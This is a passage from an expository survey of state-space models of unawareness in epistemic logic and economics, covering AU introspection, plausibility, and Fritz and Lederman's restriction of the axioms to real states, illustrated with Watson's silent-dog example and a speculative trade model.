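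Fukuda (2021), in *Unawareness without AU Introspection*, accepts it. Tada (2021), in *Unawareness and Reverse Symmetry*, reports that Fukuda makes two points: non-trivial unawareness does not need AU introspection, and without it a standard model can represent awareness of unawareness. In place of the axiom Fukuda proposes its converse, Reverse AU introspection:

U(U(E)) ⊆ U(E).

Equivalently, an agent who is aware of E is also aware of the event that she is unaware of E. A doctor who can think of AIDS can also think of someone, herself included, who has never thought of it. This condition is reasonable, but it doesn't restrict the standard K with truth, because U(U(E)) is then always empty. It is a restriction only when necessitation fails. K₂, for example, satisfies it when truth holds, since U₂(U₂(E)) is then D, which is a subset of every U₂(E).

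Fukuda's second point is more interesting, because people do sometimes realise that there are things they have never considered. But the standard operator models this realisation wrongly. In Watson's model, the event that he is unaware of something is {c}, and he never knows {c}. The argument given for K₁ shows that in every finite model with truth and positive introspection, the agent never knows that she is unaware of something, even though she is aware of each particular gap in her awareness. Dekel and colleagues thought that a sensible agent would instead know that she has gaps without being aware of any particular one.

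### Which properties collapse into one another

How much else must be given up along with AU introspection depends on how U is defined. In *Note on unawareness*, Chen, Ely and Luo (2012) prove that, for plausible unawareness and under mild conditions, negative introspection is equivalent to KU and AU introspection together. If K also satisfies truth and monotonicity, negative introspection is equivalent to AU introspection alone. According to Tada, the main one of these mild conditions is necessitation.

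The equivalence is easiest to see with the two-step definition, under which an agent who satisfies negative introspection for every event is aware of every event. KU and AU introspection then both hold, provided that she never knows the impossible event. Conversely, if both axioms hold, the 1998 theorem makes every U(E) empty, which is the same as negative introspection under this definition. Truth and monotonicity imply KU introspection, so AU introspection alone is enough for the converse.

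The result can fail for a single plausible U. If we define U so that Watson is aware of everything in every state, all three axioms hold, but his K still violates negative introspection at c. A similar exception arises under the infinite definition in Geanakoplos's ozone model, where every U(E) is empty and AU introspection holds, but negative introspection fails. Under the two-step definition, AU introspection fails in that model, as the equivalence requires.

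Symmetry also makes U(E) the same for every event. Suppose that K satisfies truth, monotonicity and positive introspection, but perhaps not necessitation, and define U by the two-step definition. AU introspection and symmetry are then equivalent, as noted in the discussion of K₁. KU introspection gives U(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω), and by monotonicity ¬K(Ω) lies inside every U(E). If AU introspection also holds, then U(E) = ¬K(Ω) for every event, so U(E) = U(¬E). Conversely, positive introspection ensures that the agent is aware of E exactly when she is aware of being aware of it, so U(E) = U(A(E)). Symmetry then gives U(E) = U(U(E)), which implies AU introspection.

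Under the two-step definition, symmetry also implies that an agent is unaware of either everything or nothing. A model that keeps necessitation and allows some unawareness must therefore give up both symmetry and AU introspection. The infinite definition is less restrictive, since under it Watson's U satisfies symmetry and violates only AU introspection.

Tada does the opposite, keeping AU introspection and giving up symmetry, but he needs a different knowledge operator to do so. His agent perceives only some of the basic propositions, and she knows an event only if it lies entirely within the states she can describe with them. If she misses even one proposition, necessitation and monotonicity both fail. She also never knows that she does not know an event, because the states where she does not know it always include some that she cannot describe. She is therefore aware of an event only where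 she knows it, so the model excludes ordinary ignorance, in which she wonders whether something is true, although the standard model handles it well.

The standard operator has the reverse problem of turning unawareness into a kind of ignorance. In *Representing Unawareness on State Spaces*, Fukuda (2018) finds that unawareness can take only two forms, in which the agent is ignorant either of whether she knows E or of whether she knows that she does not know E. If the operator satisfies truth, monotonicity and positive introspection, then K(E) = K(K(E)), so not knowing E is the same as not knowing that one knows it, and the first form is the two-step definition.

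The second form is the infinite definition. By truth, K(E) ⊆ ¬K¬K(E), and by positive introspection and monotonicity, K(E) ⊆ K¬K¬K(E). Taking complements shows that the third term of the sequence lies inside the first. A similar argument shows that the fourth term equals the second, so the terms alternate from there on and

U(E) = ¬K¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K¬K(E).

On the silent night, Watson considers both a and b possible. At b he would know that he does not know {a}, but at a he would not, and he cannot tell which state holds. He lacks information about his own mind, and this lack of information does not seem to be the lack of conception that Schipper distinguishes from ignorance.

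Unlike subtraction, giving up AU introspection preserves every property of K, including monotonicity and necessitation. The case of the owner who explicitly knew that there was a lawsuit, but not that there either was one or was not, therefore cannot arise. The agent can also be unaware of an event when P(ω) is nonempty, so she can still compare probabilities and make choices. However, she can now be aware that she is unaware of an event. For Dekel and colleagues, ruling this out was much of what defined unawareness.

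### Requiring the axioms only at real states

Fritz and Lederman avoid this drawback by asking at which states the axioms should hold. They call a state real if it represents a situation the analyst wants the model to describe, and subjective if it helps to specify what the agent knows or is aware of at some real state. Many states are both. The real-states assumption of 1998 is separate from this distinction, and Fritz and Lederman keep it.

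Fritz and Lederman keep logic intact at every state and let the axioms on unawareness fail at states that are not real. They compare this to analyzing rational players who doubt one another's rationality. To represent the doubts, the analyst must include states where players are irrational, but she does not predict that anyone will be irrational. Dekel and colleagues do something similar in their appendix, where "There is AIDS or there is not" has no truth value in the subjective state, and nobody concludes from this that the law of excluded middle is false.

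Their three-state model from the discussion of Rathke's Theorem 1, with states α, ω₁ and ω₂, works this way. We can use Watson's possibility correspondence, P(α) = Ω, P(ω₁) = {ω₁} and P(ω₂) = {ω₂}, where α is the silent night. Only the unawareness operator differs from Watson's. At α and ω₁ the agent is unaware of just two events, {ω₁} and {α, ω₁}, and at ω₂ she is aware of every event.

She knows each event only at ω₁, so the event that she does not know it is {α, ω₂}. Further applications of ¬K alternate between {α, ω₁} and {α, ω₂}. Both contain α, so at α she does not know either event, does not know that she does not know it, and so on at every level. At α she also does not know {α, ω₁}, the event that she is unaware, and she is unaware of that event too.

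| Axiom | At α | At ω₁ | At ω₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | holds | fails | holds |
| KU introspection | holds | fails | holds |
| AU introspection | holds | holds | holds |

At ω₁ the agent is unaware of {ω₁}, yet she knows it and knows that she is unaware of it. No situation could be like that, so the analyst has to treat ω₁ as a state that only helps to describe α. At α all three axioms hold and the agent is unaware of something, while necessitation and monotonicity hold at every state. The 1998 theorem rules out this combination when the three axioms hold at every state.

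A state like ω₁ is unavoidable. By the first two steps of the 1998 proof, an agent who is unaware of E does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of E. If K comes from a possibility correspondence, there must be a state she considers possible where she knows that she is unaware of E, and KU introspection fails in that state.

Fritz and Lederman also determine exactly when the repair is possible. Suppose the agent does not know the impossible event at α. Then she can be unaware of E at α, with all three axioms holding there, if and only if she neither knows E nor knows that she does not know it, and the same is true of some event F that holds at α. To build U, we set U(E) = U(F) = F and let U map every other event to the empty event. Conversely, if she is unaware of E, then U(E) is such an F.

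In Watson's model F can be {a, c}, which gives the model above. The ozone model has no suitable F, because only {b} and Ω are true in state b, and the agent knows Ω and always knows that she does not know {b}. Restricting the axioms therefore does not help with the case that Geanakoplos used to introduce unnoticed non-events, unless the modeller adds states.

### Watson with one extra state

Adding a state is also the natural step in Watson's case. If ω₁ is the night of the human intruder, the model cannot describe that night, because the dog barks and Watson should understand why. We can keep a, b and c, include the fire d from the discussion of K₁, and add an auxiliary state s that represents no situation. Let P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b}, P(d) = {d}, P(s) = {s} and P(c) = {a, b, c, s}. In c and s, Watson is unaware of every event that contains some but not all of a, b and s, and aware of all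 other events. In a, b and d, he is aware of every event. We count s as a night without an intruder or a fire.

| Event E | In words | K(E) | U(E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | a human intruder | {a} | {c, s} |
| {a, b} | some intruder | {a, b} | {c, s} |
| {c, d, s} | no intruder | {d, s} | {c, s} |
| {a, b, d} | an intruder or a fire | {a, b, d} | {c, s} |
| {c, s} | neither an intruder nor a fire | {s} | {c, s} |
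| {d} | a fire | {d} | ∅ |
| {a, b, c, s} | no fire | {a, b, c, s} | ∅ |
| Ω | the certain event | Ω | ∅ |

All three axioms hold at a, b, c and d. On the silent night Watson knows that there is no fire, knows that there either is one or is not, and is unaware of intruders. Under K₁ the first and third held, but not the second. He is now also unaware of both "some intruder" and "an intruder or a fire", as one would expect if he has not thought about intruders, whereas under K₁ he was aware of the former but not the latter. The one remaining oddity is that he is aware of {c}. He never knows it, so he always knows that he does not know it, and by plausibility this makes him aware of it.

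The obvious worry is that Watson considers s possible at c, and at s he knows that he is unaware of the human intruder. If P(c) lists the possibilities as he sees them, he is having the very thought that an unaware man cannot have. Fritz and Lederman concede that their subjective states do not describe possibilities as the agent perceives them, but they think no such description is needed. The states have meaning only through what they imply about knowledge and awareness at real states.

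This position is consistent, but it changes what the possibility correspondence means. Membership in P(c) no longer means that Watson regards a state as a way things might be. The subjective states of Dekel and colleagues and the smaller spaces of Heifetz and colleagues keep that meaning, because a state without a truth value for "human intruder" reasonably represents how the night looks to someone who has not thought of an intruder.

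Fritz and Lederman give a partial answer with stronger axioms, which require that if the agent is aware of an event, it is common knowledge that the three axioms hold for that event. Their model satisfies the stronger axioms at α because any event the agent is aware of at α is one she is aware of in every state. The five-state model satisfies them at c for the same reason. The violations at s concern only events that Watson is not aware of at c, so at c he does not consider a violation possible for any event he is aware of.

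Subtraction is unnecessary and harmful in such a model. At a real state, plausibility already ensures that Watson does not know what he is unaware of, so subtracting U(E) from K(E) can remove only auxiliary states. The only state where Watson knows {c, s} is s, where he is unaware of it. Under the subtracted operator he never knows {c, s}, so the event that he does not know it is Ω. Since he knows Ω at c, plausibility fails there. An auxiliary state helps only because the agent knows something in it that she is unaware of, and subtraction is meant to remove that knowledge.

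The approach can also represent an agent who suspects gaps in her own awareness. Fritz and Lederman give an example with four states. At state 1 the agent considers all four possible, and at each of the others she considers only the actual one. At 1 she is unaware of every event that separates any of the states 2, 3 and 4 from one another. At 2 she is unaware of the events that separate 3 from 4, at 3 of those that separate 2 from 4, and at 4 of those that separate 2 from 3. She is unaware of something in every state, so at 1 she knows that she is unaware of something. Yet there is no particular event that she knows she is unaware of, and all three axioms hold at 1, a result that giving up AU introspection could not produce.

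### Attending, conceiving and processing

Restricting the axioms does not avoid Fritz and Lederman's theorem that awareness is all or nothing, because the theorem's conditions need to hold at only one state. The five-state model avoids the theorem by violating one of those conditions, that anyone aware of a conjunction is aware of both conjuncts. On the silent night, Watson is aware of {d}, the fire, but of neither "a human intruder or a fire" nor "a dog intruder or a fire", whose conjunction is {d}.

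Whether this is acceptable depends on which of their three senses of awareness we mean: attending, conceiving or processing. The inspector could conceive of the silent dog but did not attend to it. He might also be unable to process a very complicated tautology about the dog, even though he has every concept in it.

For attention, they imagine the inspector later that day, attending to whether the dog barked but not to whether Holmes is smoking a pipe. He presumably isn't attending to the conditional "if Holmes is smoking, then the dog barked" either. But "the dog barked" is the same event as "the dog barked, and if Holmes is smoking, then the dog barked", because both hold in the same states. So he attends to the conjunction but not to its second part.

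Their example for conceiving is someone who has the concept of a sheep but not of a black hole. She can conceive of there being a sheep and there being no sheep. This is the impossible event, which is the same event as there being a black hole and there being no black hole. She can therefore conceive of the black hole conjunction, taken as an event, without being able to conceive of its parts.

Processing is different because it concerns sentences. To process "there is a black hole and there is no black hole", a person has to deal with the words, so it seems that someone who can process a conjunction can generally process each half. Fagin and Halpern noticed an exception. A person may see that an enormous sentence has the form "φ and not φ", and so know that it is false, without being able to process φ. Still, Fritz and Lederman leave open whether a standard state space can model processing,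 but claim that it can model the other two senses.

Both of their examples depend on event sufficiency. If "the dog barked" and the longer conjunction are different events, the inspector no longer attends to a conjunction without attending to its parts. Heifetz and colleagues treat them as different, because in the lattice the longer event has a richer base space. The argument therefore shows that someone who already accepts ordinary events should reject the condition on conjunctions, but it gives a defender of the lattice no reason to accept ordinary events.

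Fritz and Lederman replace the rejected condition with the assumption that, at each state, a partition determines what the agent is aware of. The partition represents a question, and the agent attends to a question if she attends to all its partial answers, so she is aware of exactly the unions of cells. Her awareness is therefore closed under negation and conjunction, and she is always aware of Ω. The five-state model has this form, and at c the cells are {c}, {d} and {a, b, s}.

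### Back to explicit belief

Fritz and Lederman also doubt that the plausibility axiom holds for attention, even at real states. A reader knows that there are more than four stars in the universe, but was probably not attending to the number of stars before reading this sentence. Plausibility would imply that people attend to everything they know. Without it, K and U overlap at real states, and K becomes implicit knowledge.

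Fritz and Lederman then in effect introduce subtraction. In their decision theory, the agent has probabilities for all events, but in a given choice she uses only those for the events she is attending to. She explicitly believes an event if she is attending to it and is certain of it. This is implicit belief restricted by awareness, as in Fagin and Halpern's model, but with a list of events in place of a list of sentences. Since the list always contains Ω, explicit belief satisfies necessitation, and it satisfies monotonicity for conclusions she attends to. Plausibility, which rules out any knowledge without awareness, fails. A defender of subtraction and a defender of the standard operator can thus accept the same model and disagree only about which of its two operators should be called knowledge.

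Their example of speculative trade shows that implicit knowledge can still drive choices in such a model. It has five equally likely states. An act f pays 1, 5, 7, 5 and 1 in states 1 to 5, and an act g always pays 4. Bob has no information, so he expects 3.8 from f and prefers g. In states 2, 3 and 4, Alice learns the exact state, and f pays more than 4. In state 1 she considers 1, 2 and 3 possible, and in state 5 she considers 3, 4 and 5 possible, so in both she expects 13/3 from f. So in every state Alice prefers f and Bob prefers g, and this is common knowledge even though they share a prior.

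The three axioms hold at state 1, where Alice is unaware of the events that separate state 2 from state 3. But her unawareness plays no part in the calculation. She chooses f because she fails to infer from the absence of a signal that the state must be 1 or 5, and she loses 0.2 on average, like Geanakoplos's bettor. If she used only the events she is aware of at state 1, she could not calculate the expected payoff of f, because f pays 5 in state 2 and 7 in state 3.
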